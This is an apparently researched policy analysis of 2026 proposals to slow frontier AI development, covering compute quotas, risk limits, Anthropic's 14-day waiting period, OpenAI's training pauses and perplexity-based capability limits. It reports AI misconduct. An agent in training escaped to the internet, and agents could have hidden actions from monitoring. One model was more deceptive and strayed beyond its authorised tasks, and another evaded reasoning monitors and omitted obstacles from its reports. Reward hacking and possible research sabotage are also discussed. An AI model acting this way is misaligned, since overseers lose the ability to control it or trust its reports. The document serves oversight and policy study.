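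Mowshowitz finds the risk limit the most interesting of the proposals, but it is also the easiest to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Quotas are harder to corrupt because they are the same for everyone and a breach is easier to prove. Even honest assessors might disagree widely. Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. With such a split, the average would depend mainly on whom the government appointed and how it weighted their estimates. METR, the obvious candidate to assess the risk, gave no numerical risk estimates in the report on AI companies that the group cites as a precedent.

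### What 1 percent a month adds up to

The figure of 1 percent comes from an example. The AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed takeoff, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of takeover. It also supposes that the rule could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. With three companies, each at the limit every month:

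total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly limit)^(companies × months)

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 percent

But 18 months is how long takeoff would last without the rule. If the rule added a year, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60 percent.

| Companies | Length of takeoff | Monthly limit for each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 1% | 42% |
| 4 | 18 months | 1% | 52% |
| 3 | 30 months | 1% | 60% |
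| 3 | 30 months | 0.57% | 40% |
| 3 | 10 years | 0.14% | 40% |

A slower takeoff or a larger number of companies therefore requires a lower monthly risk limit. Regulators could avoid this problem by setting a risk budget for the whole takeoff and dividing it up, but they would have to guess how long takeoff would last. The group would allow a higher limit in the dangerous months and expects less risk in the early ones. This changes when the risk occurs, but the total risk still has to fit the budget.

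The formula also treats the companies' risks as independent. If all three used similar methods and had the same hidden flaw, their risks would overlap. In the extreme case where all three fail together, 18 months at 1 percent a month would give a total risk of about 17 percent. Assessors who looked at each company separately could not tell the government which total applied.

Even the strictest of these limits, 1 percent, is far looser than the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1 percent risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident could be human extinction. The group itself makes the comparison with aviation. It defends the 1 percent figure only as better than what it expects otherwise, and warns that even this might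 be very hard to achieve.

### If China does not slow down

The usual objection to American rules is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is 4 to 8 months ahead in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. China would then be moving at one third to two thirds of its present speed, so the project assumes that a large part of Chinese progress comes from the US. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and they use algorithms that American researchers discovered.

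Kokotajlo concludes that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies. If so, China may also obtain any superhuman model that an American company races to build, and the US could gain a longer lead by slowing its research while rushing to improve security. This is a good argument for better security, but it supports a slowdown only if companies use the time to protect their models, which none of the compute quotas requires.

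*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) bases its reply on hardware instead. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and this advantage should become more valuable as AI does more of the research, because chips can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. A few months' delay in research would not remove it. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. If three companies shared the American total equally, each would have only three times as much compute as the Chinese project. The advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work.

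The AI Futures Project says the US could speed up again if China got close. But the US would then be abandoning its safeguards during a race, with more capable AI than when the slowdown began. The group thinks a purely domestic slowdown can gain at most a year, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement.

### Stored-up compute

Chip factories would keep making chips during a slowdown. When the slowdown ended, companies could put all the new chips into research at once, including those that had been serving customers. Takeoff would then be faster than if nobody had slowed down.

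Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if compute kept growing during a pause. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows 100-fold during the pause, an explosion that would have lasted a year lasts about two weeks. After another 100-fold increase, it lasts less than a day. Algorithms can also accumulate if researchers keep discovering methods they aren't yet allowed to use.

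The same figures suggest that a short pause might do little to delay superintelligence. Compute in this forecast grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, and a year of that growth would make takeoff roughly three times as fast. After a one-year pause, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months might last little more than six, so superintelligence would arrive at about the same time as without the pause. A pause that expired with no further limits could therefore turn a fairly gradual takeoff into a rapid one. The year would still be useful if the government spent it on security and auditors, or if quotas remained in force afterwards.

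### The international version

The AI Futures Project had published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in early July. In its scenario, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries ban runaway intelligence explosions, and companies publish their AI research. In the mid-2030s, they pause development at AI that outperforms top human experts. Life still changes extremely fast. At times the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

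Each government would regulate its own companies and let the other check the results. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which countries could declare and inspect. A secret project would have only the rest. He argues that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. But if takeoff is slow and needs many chips, it is relatively easy to police.

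The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with stored-up compute. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and vice versa. The countries would also build their new data centres abroad, the US in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could seize or destroy them with less risk of starting a world war. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the chips they had added since signing it.

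Forethought doubts that this would work. A violation might take days to detect, by which time the explosion could be over, and the cheating country might already have copied its best models elsewhere. The other side might also decide not to retaliate, because the fear of being struck back, which prevents nuclear war, would here discourage a country from enforcing the deal. By 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the US, but only a tenth as much if both lost the chips at risk, so China would weaken its own position by punishing an American violation. It would also have to wreck factories and robots, a large part of both economies, to stop the US from rebuilding.

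Forethought suggests limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Limiting chips may also be less safe, because companies with plenty of chips can run large models that reason in readable text, while the most efficient software may reason in ways that people cannot follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but would start with limited chips because that choice is easier to reverse.

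*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see and threaten each other's compute, but not how they would make decisions together. The plan's creators give anything like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He now says the scenario should have begun with American rules, followed by talks if China raced ahead.

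### Preparing before slowing down

American rules would need a legal basis. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already impose a slowdown with little preparation. A commenter on the project's blog replied that no existing law mentions the allocation of compute, that courts would likely reject a novel use of emergency powers, and that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another commenter pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

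The government can act quickly against a finished model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Controlling how a company uses its own chips is harder, because auditors need continuing access to the company. METR entered Anthropic by invitation, which a company can withdraw when the findings become damaging. Some of the blog's readers recommend giving auditors a legal right of access, like the one bank examiners have.

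The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, would build this capacity first and slow research only if certain conditions arose. The government would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or safety research. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP worries that a needless slowdown would sacrifice new medicines and economic growth, but also that a public backlash could lead to crude measures, such as a ban on data centres.

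The plan proposes 23 preparatory steps, chosen to be worthwhile even if research automation proves harmless. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, protection for whistleblowers, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything it does. Stricter controls on chip exports would lengthen the American lead, giving the US more time to slow down if it had to.

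People who disagree about takeoff could still agree on thresholds in advance. Someone who doubts that research automation will greatly accelerate AI can accept a strict threshold because they expect no company to reach it. The weakness is that people may recognize too late that a threshold has been crossed. IFP noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August, yet by November METR had concluded that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project fears that by the time everyone agrees a company has reached the Automated Coder, more dangerous milestones will also have passed. In August its members were divided over whether to slow down aggressively at once, though all wanted to start with moderate trials, such as a safety quota of 5 to 20 percent. By November, Lifland was arguing that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible.

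## Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

Anthropic adopted a small, voluntary slowdown on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build later ones, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These measures are much weaker than what Anthropic had once promised. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

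### From a promise to pause to a promise to wait

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause training, whatever its competitors did.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The argument about competitors has some merit, but every other developer can make it, and it applies to almost any precaution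 that puts a developer at a disadvantage.

By June, Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In an essay that month, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those for aviation, with technical testing of frontier models.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

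Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believed that with current models to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that the US seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

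On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, and Anthropic said it was relying on an expected one. Meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to stop under the policy as it stood after February. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the new measures followed within three weeks.

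### The training delay and the other measures

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November and will now start in January at the earliest. It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

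Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now moving too, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, many of which its models found. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.

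The pause in releases widens the gap between the AI inside Anthropic and the AI outsiders can examine. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait may matter that much to Anthropic's position in the race, but it would hardly delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median delay of two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November. The value of the wait therefore depends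 almost entirely on what the security and alignment teams achieve in that time.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei wants Congress to require more of every company at or near the frontier than Anthropic has promised by itself. His proposed law has five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
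- Government agencies, or outside organisations with a government licence, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
- Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
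- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent "full RSI", the closed loop in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He accepts some use of AI in AI research. Companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make calculations on their chips more efficient, and he wants a principled line somewhere between these uses and full RSI.

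Under Amodei's proposal, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both provisions. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He agrees that the government should be able to block models, but expects its judgments to be contested because nobody can yet measure the risks well. For now, he would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research than ask whether their safety work has kept up.

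### How a wait slows the feedback loop

Research continues during a waiting period, but staff use an older model, so each improvement takes longer to speed up the work on the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Amodei describing the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

Suppose a company needs 60 days to develop each model with the help of the last one. In the simplest case, the company makes no progress at all during the wait:

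length of cycle = development time + waiting period

If development takes 60 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days, or by 23 percent, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 150 percent. If better AI shortens development to 14 days, a 14-day wait doubles the cycle. Because the wait has a fixed length, it takes up a larger share of each cycle as development gets faster.

| Development time | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
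|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.2 times as long | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 14 days | 2 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |

A wait also rules out the most extreme form of a software explosion. In the simplified equation for r = 2, software doubles infinitely often within a finite time, because every improvement speeds up research immediately. If a company has to wait 14 days, no discovery can speed up its research for at least 14 days. A wait that covers only new models would be less strict, because the company could still find cheaper ways to run its older models or give them better tools.

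The table overstates the delay, since the company does make some progress with the older model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, the wait costs:

days lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/g)

When a new model speeds up research by 25 percent, a 14-day wait sets research back by only 2.8 days, which lengthens a 60-day cycle by about 5 percent rather than 23 percent. The setback grows to 7 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and to 12.6 days if research becomes ten times as fast. The setback therefore approaches the full 14 days only when models improve in large steps.

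Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect over all of takeoff. If a company kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would arrive about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous.

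Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Their figures fit Lifland's, but they used a model from Lifland's group, so their results do not independently confirm his.

Neither the 14-day nor the 60-day wait would gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because each day of the 60-day wait delays superintelligence less than each day of the 14-day wait.

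### The nine-month version

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which is three times the longest wait that Amodei would start with. The group argues that the rule would have the largest effect if takeoff was fast, and therefore more dangerous. When AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose the rule.

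The calculation above supports this claim if companies obey. But the temptation to cheat would grow in the same way. If models improved enormously in nine months, a company could gain a great deal from a few secret days of research with its newest model.

Compared with compute caps, the rule would allow faster progress at first and slow it more at higher levels of capability. It would also delay when the AI doing the research could sabotage it or pass its own goals to its successor. Customers would usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so society would have some time to react before the model sped up AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good as a wait, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more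 effect later.

### What counts as using a model

Anthropic's promise covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). It applies to every model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models do. According to Parekh, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

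Whether research breaks the promise depends on its purpose, which is often unclear. A researcher who asks the new model to invent a better training algorithm plainly breaks the promise. But a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research and also make the next model more capable.

A California bill from December 2026 defines the waiting period more exactly. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the period would start when a company last changed a model's weights. Until the period ended, the company could train and evaluate the model, offer it to customers, and run it for safety and security. The company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its training processes. Without the rule on output, the new model could write training material for its successor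 while officially doing no research.

The bill has two gaps that any waiting period could have. First, it exempts models below a certain amount of training compute, so a company could do its research with a new small model, which may already be better than the older large models that the wait would allow. Second, customers can use the newest model immediately, so a start-up could do AI research with it, and the results might reach the developer. elifland and romeo also consider a uniform wait, which would keep new models from customers as well. This would close the second gap, but the company would lose sales.

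The exemption for safety work is hard to avoid, since researchers need to test a new model before they can trust it. The AI Futures Project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring unless this made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. But testing a new model is different from relying on it to do safety research. People know least about the model during the wait, and if it has the wrong goals, it could mislead them about its own safety or its successor's.

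### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders cannot tell from a finished product which model helped to build it. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They would work inside a company continuously, check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would also help to assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, and gave METR, which measured Anthropic's recent acceleration, as an example of an organisation that could do the job. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

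Evaluators would need good records to check a waiting period. Larsen and Dean propose a log of everything a company runs on its chips. For each internal use of a model, the log would record the model, the user and any research jobs the model launched. An evaluator could then search for experiments a model had started during its waiting period.

Ideas are harder to trace than experiments. A researcher could ask the new model what to try next and then set up the experiment by hand, leaving nothing in the log to link the experiment to the model. Evaluators could read the conversation if the company had kept it, but they would have to decide whether it counted as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such judgments. If the wait were very short, checks could also come too late. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks,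 and a 14-day wait could be over by then.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders expected a careful company at the frontier to make its competitors more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they may also have to copy its practices to attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

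Amodei admits that the strategy involves a conflict, because a company has more influence when it leads, but staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would forgo AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

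Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example without being in first place. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

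On 18 November, other critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They said the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

The 14-day wait did not satisfy such critics. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that AI will be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of models. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits would delay this loss of control by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do.

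Amodei is reluctant for Anthropic to wait longer alone because, if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, a 90-day wait could lose it most of its lead and, by his own argument, some of its influence. But Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause for much the same reason, which could justify abandoning any precaution that set the company back.

The Straits Times says the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 reflects the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier at $83 a share, and the price had since fallen below that. It rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that the shares jumped on the news.

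Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious threat to the business, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a wait long enough for Anthropic to lose customers. Competitors have not stopped. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If competitors do not adopt their own waiting periods, Anthropic's will mostly change which company is ahead.

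## OpenAI's training pause and proposed capability limits

On 25 September 2026, two months before Anthropic announced its training delay, OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models. Three days later, news broke that it had also shelved a model planned for release in October. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits for every leading developer.

### The September pause

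This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and release until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller ones continued.

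OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they should stop the activity.

On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access despite the new defences. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

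OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its newest models and all use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models continued as usual. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

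OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, which counts from the incident, since the restart came only six days after the announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before restarting, OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access during training. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment training.

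OpenAI set these conditions and judged for itself when it had met them. After the August pause, 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported complaints from internet users that the security work was a black box to outsiders. Some suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

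The permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If the same increase applied to all of OpenAI's experiments, it could run about a sixth fewer of them. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then slow by about 8 percent, or four weeks a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything, but it recurs every year.

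### The model OpenAI did not release

The shelved model was GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. These problems concerned the model's behaviour, so better network security would not have solved them.

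OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so customers did not wait long for a replacement. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

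Withholding GPT-6.1 protected customers from a model that might deceive them, but did not in itself stop OpenAI from using it for research. Customers did not notice the training pause, but researchers lost time on the newest models, including time using them as agents inside the company. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the most advanced models resumed along with training.

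Outsiders can easily notice a missing product, at least if the company has announced it, but a training pause may not affect the public until months later. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the first pause would affect later releases. A government that watched only product launches could therefore have missed the pause.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

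On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that OpenAI and other companies adopt common limits on their models, based on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that companies would promise not to cross these limits until they understood their models and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims.

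Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, though they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

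The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies now rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This works only while the text reflects what the model is doing. Pachocki wants a successor to this method before companies pass the first threshold.

Monitoring is a sensible place to start, because a company that cannot tell what its models are doing has little basis for any other claim about their safety. But "can still monitor" needs a more specific definition before it can be tested. A usable rule might state what share of deliberately planted sabotage attempts the monitors must catch, and who plants them. Such details matter for models like GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in some tests it was better than its predecessor at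 evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released the model in the same month that it proposed the criterion, and nobody has said whether the model would have passed.

Neither essay gives a number for the first limit or says when it would take effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A company could endorse the proposal as written without changing its plans. Pachocki has since been firmer, telling MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point".

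### The case for perplexity

Perplexity has some advantages as a measure for capability limits. Its logarithm, loss, keeps falling as models improve, so it does not saturate as most benchmarks do. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. Loss also tends to fall predictably as developers add data and compute, a pattern that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan helped establish in 2020. A company can therefore estimate a large model's loss from smaller models and tell a regulator, before training starts, whether the large model is likely to exceed a limit.

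Perplexity also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a limit on compute would not account for. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks this makes perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, but doubts it is exactly the right measure.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures that Pachocki gave. The perplexities below follow from the losses.

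| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

There may be little time to agree on a limit. At the recent rate that Cotra and Denain measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to the bottom two figures in about five to six months. At the rate before February 2026, the same drop would have taken about three years. A model at 0.76 already exists, so some of that time has passed.

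However, forecasting a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki can say that something important will probably happen near 0.7, but he cannot tell from the curve whether it will be a medical discovery or a new way to evade monitoring. No point on the curve obviously marks human level either, because even small language models predict text better than people do. Regulators would need other tests to judge how far ahead of people a model with a given loss is.

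### Kaplan's objections

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would treat GPT-4o the same as o1, a much more capable reasoning model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, such a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

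That would still slow progress far more than Anthropic's 14-day wait. But Ivanov's data come from a period when developers could improve their models in every way at once. If a rule blocked one route, they would put more money and talent into the others, and the slowdown would be smaller.

Kaplan mainly worries that companies would put that effort into scaling up reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained this way can learn to get high scores without doing what its developers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. The agent that reached the internet in September was undergoing reinforcement learning that already penalised such escapes. A perplexity limit would not have covered this stage of development, and might have encouraged OpenAI to do more reinforcement learning.

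Companies could also game the measure, since the limit would give them a reason to make their base models score slightly worse. If the test used computer code, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The base model would then pass, even though the finished model might be almost as capable as it would have been otherwise. A rule would have to define where pretraining ends and keep companies from moving ordinary training past that point.

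These objections apply most strongly to using a single number to decide whether training can continue. Loss could still be a useful warning sign, because an unexpected fall could prompt evaluators to examine a model before the company trains it further, even if they based the decision to continue on other evidence. Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

### Different texts and different tokens

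OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their scores are not comparable. One company's code may be more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. Loss is also an average per token, and the companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, but the first model's tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens and the second's into 200. If each model's total loss on the passage is 200, the first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second a loss of 1.00. This difference comes entirely from the tokenizers, yet it is about as large as OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-3.5.

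Dividing by characters removes the problem:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of characters

Both models then score 0.20. Companies would also have to use the same text, which is harder to arrange. If they published it, it could end up in training data and lower the scores of models that had memorised it. If they kept it secret, someone would have to hold it and run every company's models on it. Ivanov's estimate was about the same for code, web pages and a mixture, so the choice of text may matter less for measuring trends than for comparing two companies' scores.

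Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that outsiders can't compare between companies, because the change from one of a company's models to the next is already informative. Those changes are enough to spot an acceleration, but not to set a common limit. If each company could lower its loss only by a fixed amount from its present level, the leader would stay ahead, and the others would have a reason to refuse the limit.

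### Pausing without the others

Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. OpenAI also complains that a company that pauses alone cannot know whether its rivals meet the same standard. Pausing would make that company's own training safer, but a competitor with weaker security might then have the most capable model.

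OpenAI does face competitive pressure. Liu reported in August for the business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue grew 18 percent to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was above $11.5 billion. But OpenAI kept selling its products during the pause and released a new model within two months, so outsiders can't easily see the setback it describes.

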